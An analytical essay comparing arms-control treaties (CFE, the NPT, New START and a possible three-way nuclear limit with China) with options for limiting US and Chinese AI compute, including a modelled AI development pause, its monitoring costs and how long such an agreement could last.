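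New talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE, opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. They covered major weapons instead of troops, from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Eastern governments accepted that the side with more weapons should make larger cuts. By then the Soviet Union was already reducing its forces, and the larger force was about to lose its political purpose. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and their successors wanted Soviet troops to leave. In October 1990 East Germany joined West Germany and therefore NATO.

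### Equal limits and unequal cuts in the 1990 treaty

Twenty-two states signed the CFE treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), sets the same overall limits for both groups of states, along with lower limits for particular regions. The table compares the overall limits with the holdings that the Eastern states declared at signature, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists.

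| | Limit for each side | Eastern holdings | Eastern cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 (40%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 (30%) |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 (26%) |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 (19%) |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | none |

The Eastern cuts come to about 34,700 weapons, or 31 percent of the total. A congressional document reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists puts NATO's cuts at about 3,700, or 6 percent, excluding weapons inherited from East Germany. The East had to give up more than nine weapons for every one that NATO did. Helicopters were the only category in which the East was below the limit.

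Another rule limited any single country to about a third of the weapons allowed in Europe, which for tanks meant 13,300. The Soviet Union had declared 20,694, so it had to give up at least 7,394 however its allies divided the rest. According to the White House fact sheet published by The American Presidency Project, this provision constrained Soviet forces more than any other in the treaty. In MBFR, the Pact had wanted national limits to restrain West Germany.

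The treaty accounted for only part of the reduction. If NATO's 1988 estimate of 51,500 Pact tanks in Europe was right, about 18,300 of the 31,500 tanks above the new ceiling had left the Eastern total before the treaty was signed. Some had passed to unified Germany. A Senate committee report, *The CFE Treaty*, attributes the movement of Soviet weapons beyond the Urals to Gorbachev's unilateral cuts, agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and the Soviet military's wish to avoid having to destroy the weapons.

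The treaty still had a large effect on the remaining weapons. Without it, the Soviet Union could have kept equipment from Eastern Europe in its own western territory. The Soviet successor states reduced their holdings in the treaty area from 71,080 weapons in July 1992 to 39,581 in November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Zellner and Dunay, in *When the Past Meets the Future*, credit the treaty with eliminating 58,000 weapons on all sides, though they note that its division of Europe into two blocs was arguably out of date when it was signed. The parties later had to adapt the treaty.

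### Why Moscow accepted equality in 1990

Most of the CFE ceilings were far below what the stronger side had, so they could not plausibly be called a license for a general buildup. Like Senator Jackson's 1974 plan, they required the stronger side to give up its lead, which the Soviet Union had refused to do for fifteen years in the MBFR talks.

Better terms do not explain Moscow's change of position. In MBFR, NATO had asked the Warsaw Pact to withdraw about three soldiers for each one NATO withdrew. Moscow rejected this but later accepted a ratio of more than nine to one in weapons. Troops and weapons are not directly comparable, but such a large difference does not suggest that the West had made a more generous offer.

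Better verification probably helped. The CFE treaty let inspectors visit military sites, and its limits on tanks avoided the argument over which people in uniform counted as soldiers. But Gorbachev had announced large cuts before the talks opened, and his willingness to allow inspections was itself part of the change in Soviet policy. An encyclopedia article, *CFE Treaty*, concludes that the outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

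The Soviet Union also gave up much less than the nine-to-one ratio suggests. That ratio compares the ceilings with the weapons each side had at signature, but the Soviet Union was already leaving Eastern Europe and shrinking its army, so it could expect to keep fewer forces there even without a treaty. In return, it got a legal limit on NATO's weapons.

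## Late entrants to nuclear limits: the 1967 cut-off and China

The naval treaties, SALT and the CFE treaty divided weapons among states that already had them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, also had to cover states that might want them later. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

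The treaty froze the number of states allowed to have nuclear weapons at five, but set no ceiling on how many weapons those five could have. Every other state that joined accepted a ceiling of zero. This is an extreme form of grandfathering, which means exempting what existed before a rule.

The cut-off date had passed eighteen months before anyone could sign the treaty, so no government could rush to qualify. The cut-off was also easy to apply, because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion but may not know about a bomb in storage.

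### What the other states received

Article IV recognises every party's right to civil nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share it. In Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but the article gives no numbers or deadline.

In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons had to let international inspectors check that they were not diverting civil material to bombs. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, one of several works that look to the NPT as a precedent for AI, Finke (2026) calls this degree of control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept the same inspections.

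A third benefit, probably the main one for many governments, was that their neighbours would give up the bomb too. Two rivals may each think it better for neither to have nuclear weapons than for both to have them, but neither will abstain alone, because each would hate to be the only one without them. A treaty with inspections lets them abstain together, as Argentina and Brazil eventually did.

### India's charge of discrimination

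China, India's main rival, had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, before the cut-off. The treaty would therefore have left India in the position that the rivals in the example fear most. West Germany and Japan also faced nuclear-armed adversaries, but they had American protection, and India had no such ally.

India publicly objected to the NPT on principle. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India argued that the NPT lacked this balance because it stopped new states from getting nuclear weapons but left the five nuclear states free to build more. It refused to sign, exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in an essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Like Japan in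 the 1930s, India objected on grounds of status as well as security.

The usual reply is that equal rights to the bomb would make everyone less safe, India included. In 1963 President Kennedy worried about a world with as many as 25 nuclear powers. Five nuclear states make 10 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and 25 make 300. If every pair had the same small chance of war, the danger would be thirty times as great, though that assumption is too simple because most pairs of states have no quarrel. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz also argued that nuclear weapons make their owners more cautious. But for his argument to work, that caution would have to hold in every pair, because a single failure could kill millions.

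India's case partly supports the reply. Pakistan began a weapons programme in 1972 and tested within weeks of India in 1998. India now has a deterrent against China but also a second nuclear-armed neighbour.

However, the reply only justifies keeping new states out, not letting the five keep their weapons, let alone build more. India could accept that 25 nuclear powers would be a disaster and still say the fair limit was zero for everyone. The case for the treaty therefore depends heavily on Article VI.

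The five have a mixed record on that promise. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, updated with figures for 2026), the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 now. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, and the number of warheads available for military use is rising again. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, against the spirit of the NPT. The other parties gave up some of their leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty without a time limit.

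The treaty has done better at preventing new states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although alliances and cost also discouraged other states from building them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four states have about 510 warheads, or 4 percent of the world total.

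India did fairly well by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their ban on trade with states that refuse full inspections. India kept its weapons and got the civil nuclear cooperation that other states had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. Under Article IX it still cannot join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, no matter how long it has had the weapons.

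### China's late arrival

China tested its first nuclear weapon about two years before the 1967 cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. It still denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. No treaty has limited the size of China's arsenal, because the agreements that set such limits, from SALT I to New START, covered only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. New START, signed in 2010, set equal ceilings of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, according to the Arms Control Association.

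China had about 290 warheads in 2019 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*), most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Estimates for 2026 by Kristensen and colleagues follow.

| Warheads, 2026 | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases | 1,796 | 1,670 | 34 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
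| Stockpile plus retired warheads | 5,420 | 5,042 | 620 |

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025. It would need to add about 95 a year from January 2026 to reach 1,000 by January 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, still consider the Pentagon's projection potentially feasible.

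Past forecasts of China's arsenal are a poor guide because they have erred in both directions. In 1984 American military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. More recent forecasts have been too low. Mark Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

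### Why China says the others must go first

China holds that the largest arsenals must shrink before it negotiates over its own. A white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), calls on the countries with the most weapons to make "drastic and substantive reductions" and describes the goal as a "downward balance". On 16 October 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of America's or Russia's. She said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

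China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, made the same demand at the United Nations that day, but only of "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*). He clearly meant the United States, although Russia has more warheads by the estimates above.

It is unclear how far the others would have to cut. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the cut came from the military stockpile, the United States would have 1,700 warheads left, still nearly three times as many as China has. If retired warheads counted, 1,342 of the 2,000 could be weapons the United States already plans to dismantle. The 2,000 figure rests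 on Trump's account of a private exchange, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept.

The demand has an advantage for China, whose arsenal grows while the others consider whether to cut, so that a later agreement would start from a higher Chinese warhead count. Many in Washington suspect that China wants parity, but Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the current expansion will produce it. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half of the American stockpile.

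Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always set the size of its nuclear force according to its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and feared that American missiles could destroy most of their small force and American defences could stop the rest.

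Suppose one Chinese warhead in ten would survive a first strike and defences would stop half of those. A force of 290 would then deliver about 14 warheads, and a force of 1,000 would deliver 50. These percentages are invented, but they show how China could want a much larger arsenal without wanting an equal one. "Minimum" deterrence, which China says it still follows, sets no fixed ceiling because the minimum rises whenever American defences improve.

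Zhang's account would be easier to confirm if Beijing explained its buildup more fully. The Arms Control Association notes in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) that the white paper gives only a limited rationale for it, and Kristensen and colleagues say that the government has barely acknowledged its three new missile silo fields. If Zhang is right, construction should respond to changes in American defences and slow once China is confident that it can retaliate, whereas a bid for parity would continue regardless.

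### America's two-rival problem

Equal ceilings also pose a problem for the United States, which *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026) describes as having to prepare for two major nuclear rivals for the first time. An equal ceiling between two countries guarantees that neither falls behind, but one covering all three would allow China and Russia together twice as many weapons as the United States, whatever the limit.

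No set of numbers can solve this for everyone. Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese ceilings. For the United States to match its two rivals combined, U must be at least R + C. For Russia to match its two, R must be at least U + C. Adding these conditions gives

U + R ≥ U + R + 2C,

which is possible only if C is zero. At most one of the three can have the security of matching the other two, as long as they all have some weapons.

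How much a second rival matters depends on what American weapons are for. If they only have to survive an attack and destroy enough in return, a second rival changes little, which was Senator Fulbright's point about surplus missiles in 1972. If they also have to destroy enemy missiles in their silos, the United States needs more warheads for every new silo. Zhang counts about 320 Chinese silos built since 2020. Aiming two warheads at each would take about 640 warheads, or about two fifths of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy.

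The worry also assumes that Russia and China would act together, or that one would attack after the other had exhausted American forces. Russia can benefit without any coordination, though. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes the Chinese buildup because it helps Russia against the United States. But if Washington adds warheads to cover both rivals, it increases the threat that Zhang says is driving China's expansion.

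### Three rules for three arsenals

The table applies each rule to the military stockpiles. The second row uses the Pentagon's projection for China and keeps the American and Russian stockpiles unchanged. The last column shows how many warheads Russia and China would have together for every 100 American ones if all three countries filled their ceilings.

| | Russia | United States | China | Total | Rivals' warheads per 100 American |
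|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 | 8,720 | 136 |
| 2030, no agreement | 4,400 | 3,700 | 1,000 | 9,100 | 146 |
| Freeze at today's forces | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 | 8,720 | 136 |
| Equal ceiling of 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 11,100 | 200 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
| 5:5:1 ratio | 3,500 | 3,500 | 700 | 7,700 | 120 |
| 5:6:1 ratio | 3,000 | 3,600 | 600 | 7,200 | 100 |

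China would refuse the freeze because it would give up 380 expected warheads, while the others would give up nothing they are assumed to be planning. That difference should make the freeze attractive to Washington, but the Senate might object to Russia's lead of 700 warheads. The lead comes from shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has nearly 1,800 and the United States about 200.

An equal ceiling of 3,700 would let China add 3,080 warheads, about five times what it has now. The permitted total would be 27 percent higher than today's, and critics could call it a licence for a buildup with more reason than they had in 1974. China would be unlikely to reach the ceiling soon. Kristensen and colleagues think China would need to produce more nuclear material to add over 1,000 warheads by 2035, and Zhang, who considers material a weaker constraint than many assume, still rules out parity. The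 United States would probably refuse, because Russia and China together would be allowed twice as many warheads as it would. Russia would have to scrap 700 warheads while China could build more.

The ceiling of 1,000 comes closest to China's "downward balance", and China could still build everything the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. But the United States would have to scrap 73 percent of its stockpile and Russia 77 percent, and both would refuse. Russia would also object, as the Soviet Union did in SALT, that the agreement left out British and French warheads, which total 515.

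China would refuse the 5:5:1 ratio, which would fix its arsenal at a fifth of the American one and 300 warheads below its expected size. This ratio is one of the better options for the United States, though Russia and China combined would still have more warheads. Only the 5:6:1 ratio would let the United States match their combined total, but Russia has insisted on equality with the United States since the 1970s and would not accept a lower limit.

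When the United States faces two rivals, the equal ceilings that the Senate demanded in 1972 are the worst rule in the table for it, and a ratio is the best.

Changing the unit being limited would change which countries object. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles in January 2026 than either Russia or the United States. An equal ceiling on those launchers could require China to make the first cuts, even though it has a sixth as many warheads as the United States. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so it could accept New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads without changing anything, but a freeze on deployed warheads would hold it at about 34.

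Zhang's explanation of the buildup suggests a bargain of offsetting asymmetries, in which China would accept fewer warheads if the United States limited its missile defences. China would then have fewer weapons but more confidence that some would get through. In 2002 Washington withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and New START did not meaningfully limit them. China would therefore have good reason to doubt that a new limit would last. The United States, for its part, would be giving up protection against North Korea as well as China.

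### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while Russia and the United States worked out a successor, but President Trump declined. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By making China's participation a condition, Washington gave up immediately available limits on Russia to seek a deal that Beijing was refusing to discuss.

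Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal under which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

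Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement does not mention limits, and Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders set no timetable.

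Xi's own statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts first. This could mean that China's position was changing, but Mao Ning had called such talks impossible only a month earlier, and Xi, as host, might have avoided the subject. It would be stronger evidence of change if China were willing to discuss numbers in the new dialogue. China and the United States last held formal arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

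Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed in December that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. He intends this as a first step towards negotiated cuts. The effect on China would depend largely on how the freeze treated its new silos. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them, which would leave about 200 empty. If the freeze counted the empty silos as existing forces, as unfinished silos were counted in 1972, China could keep filling them. Otherwise, the freeze would stop its buildup partway, and Beijing would probably reject it. As of early December, Washington, Moscow and Beijing were not negotiating limits with one another.

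## Dividing AI compute between the United States and China

The United States has about six times as many nuclear warheads in its military stockpile as China. Its lead in compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI systems, is about as large or somewhat larger. A treaty limiting compute would have to settle whether China may catch up, and whether the United States must reduce its own compute to make the two equal.

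### How large the American lead is

In October, Parrack (2026) put the American lead in compute at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Two weeks later, Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. In December, the American research firm Rhodium Group forecast in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the lead would be six or seven to one in 2027, but twelve to one if Washington enforces strict chip controls.

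The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Counting only chips inside China would leave out the rented compute and make the American lead look larger.

Smuggling makes the count harder still. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They note that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of that gap comes from accounting differences, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. But the servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. This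 is good evidence that AI chips reach China through other countries. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is less certain because it relies on private data.

Hidden chips in China can change the ratio a great deal because China's stock is small. If the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100, the ratio is nine to one. If China has another 50 units that nobody counted, the ratio is six to one.

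Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models vary even more. In the spring, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported a Stanford finding that the top American model led the top Chinese model by only 2.7 percent. Fortune (2026) quoted the conclusion that China appeared to have nearly erased the American lead. But Brookings put China several months or more behind, and in November Wang estimated the lag at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

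These findings are compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take many months to close. The gap may also have widened since the spring. For a treaty, it is more useful to measure the gap in months, since that suggests how long a government would have to respond if the other side broke the rules.

The United States is further ahead in compute than in models partly because research does not speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. Chinese labs also learn from American ones, for example by training their models on the outputs of American models.

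### The three rules applied to a 10:1 stock

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute and China has 100. The table shows how much each would have under different rules if both reached their ceilings.

| | United States | China | Total | American change | Chinese change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's stocks | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:1 ratio after a 20 percent cut | 800 | 80 | 880 | −200 | −20 |
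| 5:3 ratio at the American level | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | 0 | +500 |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | +900 |
| Equal ceiling of 550 | 550 | 550 | 1,100 | −450 | +450 |
| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 100 | 100 | 200 | −900 | 0 |

A freeze requires no cuts, but each country gives up whatever it would otherwise have built. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the American lead ranges from 3:1 to 17:1, depending mainly on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how quickly China expands its own chip production.

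The same uncertainty affects a fixed ratio that lets both stocks grow. Suppose the American stock reaches 5,000 by 2030, so that a 10:1 ratio allows China 500. If China would otherwise trail by three to one, it would have about 1,670 without the limit, and the ratio would cut that by 70 percent. If it would trail by 17 to one, it would have about 290, and the ratio would not restrict it.

The effect of a freeze would also depend on what it counts as existing. The 1972 freeze counted missile launchers under construction as existing forces. Counting chips on order the same way would probably favor the United States, because its companies spend far more. According to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

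An equal ceiling at the American level requires no cuts, but it lets the combined total rise by 82 percent, with all of the growth in China. If China doubled its stock every six months, it would reach the ceiling in 20 months. The higher limit would be of little use to China if it could not get the chips, so it would have good reason to ask Washington to end its export controls as part of the bargain. If the controls stayed, the 900 units of headroom would resemble the American right to 2,400 missiles and bombers after 1974, which Congress would not pay to use.

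A ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up 90 percent of its compute and China none. Even the 1990 treaty on conventional forces cut the Eastern states' weapons by only 31 percent. American chips also serve paying customers, so a cut this large would shut down most of the country's AI services. The ceiling of 550 keeps the total unchanged, but it combines the political problems of the other two ceilings, since the United States would be scrapping chips while China built them.

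The parties could instead set equal ceilings on the compute they use for research and leave the rest unlimited. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI systems. In the 10:1 example, each side would use 50 units for research, leaving the United States with 950 and China with 50. This would give China equality in research at little cost to American companies. But the same chips can do either job, so the United States could switch its spare 950 units to research. Inspectors would therefore have to check how each side used its chips as well as count them.

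### A ratio already in American law

The United States already uses a ratio to limit some chip sales to China, though it set the rule unilaterally, not by agreement. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. One condition was that the total processing power of the H200s shipped to China could not exceed half that of the H200s American customers had received.

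This 2:1 ratio is much more generous to China than the ratio of existing stocks. If it covered all chips, and the United States added 500 units to its 1,000 while China added the full 250 to its 100, the American lead would fall from ten to one to a little over four to one. But the rule covers only H200s and similar chips, and American companies also buy newer chips that China cannot buy. The rule also places no limit on chips that China makes itself.

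The H200 policy appears to still be in force. A broader regulation took effect on 19 November, and the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not include a repeal of the policy. On 2 December Rhodium Group still treated a rollback of H200 licences as a possible future step. Neither source directly confirms that the policy remains in force, but both would probably have noticed a repeal.

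The ratio has not been the main restriction on sales so far. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Chinese government has been slower, and in August it was licensing imports one case at a time, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

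The November regulation makes that harder. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is the processing power of about 760 H200s, totalled across linked sites. Beijing is therefore keeping most of the chips out of the mainland while Washington restricts Chinese companies' use of them elsewhere. The regulation also assigns compute to the country of the company using it, wherever the chips are, and a treaty would also need a rule for deciding which country compute belongs to.

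### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, has proposed a more ambitious arrangement called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Without an agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the main steps. The two countries reach their agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

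Plan A also makes research transparent, so a discovery in one country quickly becomes known in others. A co-author, replying to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, said the plan creates conditions for more companies in more countries to have frontier AI. China could therefore come closer to American models without matching American compute. The treaties on ships and missiles offered the weaker side nothing comparable.

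Each country could also destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own by doing so. This would give China something close to a veto even if it had far fewer chips. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a related form of deterrence, in which states prevent a rival from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage its projects.

A veto of this kind is drastic, and with stocks of 1,000 and 100, the United States would lose ten times as much compute as China if either side used it. The essay argues that if China's economy depended less on chips, China might gain from triggering the destruction, and that American leaders would refuse the arrangement for that reason. China might in turn worry about an unstable American president. Warning would also be less clear than with nuclear missiles, which radar can detect, because experts might disagree about whether an AI project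 was dangerous.

The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling smaller disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company makes a discovery that American regulators want to ban and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to ban it in both countries. The plan's author replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none, and invited better proposals. That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point, but governments would probably want to know how a dispute could be decided against them before making their economies vulnerable to each other.

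### How Gan models cheating

An agreement has to make cheating unattractive, however it divides compute. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower at a future stage when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both stop advancing their models but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development.

The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at speed *a*, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If *G* is the gap between them and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, then

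follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*.

When the leader pauses, the gap shrinks at this speed. Starting from *G*₀, it reaches zero after

*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) months.

Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn, and the follower's own research has to close the last part of the gap. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's research, the catch-up time is twice the lag, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

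A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. However, this comparison changes diffusion as well as compute, since Gan gives the equal-compute follower no diffusion. Allowing some would make the follower even faster.

The follower in the 12-month case is also weaker than China appears to be. Its own research matches what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could produce, and most of its progress comes from diffusion. Gan's formula gives about 11 months for a follower with no diffusion and a tenth of the leader's compute, which is close to the original 12 months but for a different reason.

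The catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover a secret advance and respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both respect the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. It therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it.

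If monitoring would detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of catching it within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

For this to reach 32 percent, *m* must be about 0.383/*w*. A 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032 a month, and a 4.4-month window requires 0.087, about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Neither government would spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the costs Gan assumes, the highest rate they would pay for is 0.056. An agreement then needs a window of at least 6.9 months, so it could not begin if the follower had equal compute and was six months behind. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the minimum window to about 3.5 months and make an agreement possible in that case.

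The window also shrinks over time, because Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to do it with. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In month 19 it drops below 6.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring. Requiring both sides to do the same safety research would delay that point to month 26, and halving monitoring costs would delay it to month 32. All three dates fall before the end of Plan A's pause, which would last 60 months.

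### Equal capability and unequal stakes

If the two countries have equally capable models, either one can take the lead immediately by secretly advancing its own. No amount of monitoring can deter this if any lead is decisive, so Gan considers how long a decisive lead would have to be. If six months of full-speed progress were decisive, an agreement could never start. If a decisive lead took 12 months, an agreement could last about 12 months, and if it took 18 months, about 23 months.

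The results also depend on how much control each side expects to have. In the main example, the leader and the follower each expect half of the control that AI will bring, whether they cooperate or race, and the agreement lasts 19 months. If the leader expects 45 percent, the agreement lasts almost 26 months. At 55 percent it lasts 11 months, and at 60 percent only three. The follower gains less from cooperating when it expects a smaller share, which makes cheating more attractive.

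Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model therefore shows how the factors interact, but its dates are not forecasts for a real treaty. It also leaves out false alarms and the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's facilities.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, but in the main example a leader that never responded would still finish first after the pause ended. A secret advance by the follower therefore matters only if the follower could use a temporary lead. In setting the payoffs, Gan further assumes that racing is not too dangerous. Gan's simulation of both countries at full speed gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If a race were that risky, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond would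 not be credible. An agreement would then be workable only from about month 6 to month 10.

### What ceilings on compute would change

Gan lets compute grow throughout the pause, so the window would shrink because a country that cheated later would have more chips. Fixed ceilings would prevent this.

A small change to Gan's formula allows a rough comparison of the different rules. It keeps the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, leaves out diffusion, and holds compute at the ceiling. If *c* is a country's compute as a share of the American stock when the pause begins, the country needs 5.07/√*c* months to close a six-month gap and 17.3/√*c* months to make the progress that the United States would have made in a year of normal growth.

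| | American ceiling | Chinese ceiling | Months for China to close a six-month gap | Months for the United States to gain a year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 17 |
| 10:1 ratio after a 20 percent cut | 800 | 80 | 18 | 19 |
| 5:3 ratio at the American level | 1,000 | 600 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 17 |
| Equal ceiling of 550 | 550 | 550 | 7 | 23 |
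| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 100 | 100 | 16 | 55 |

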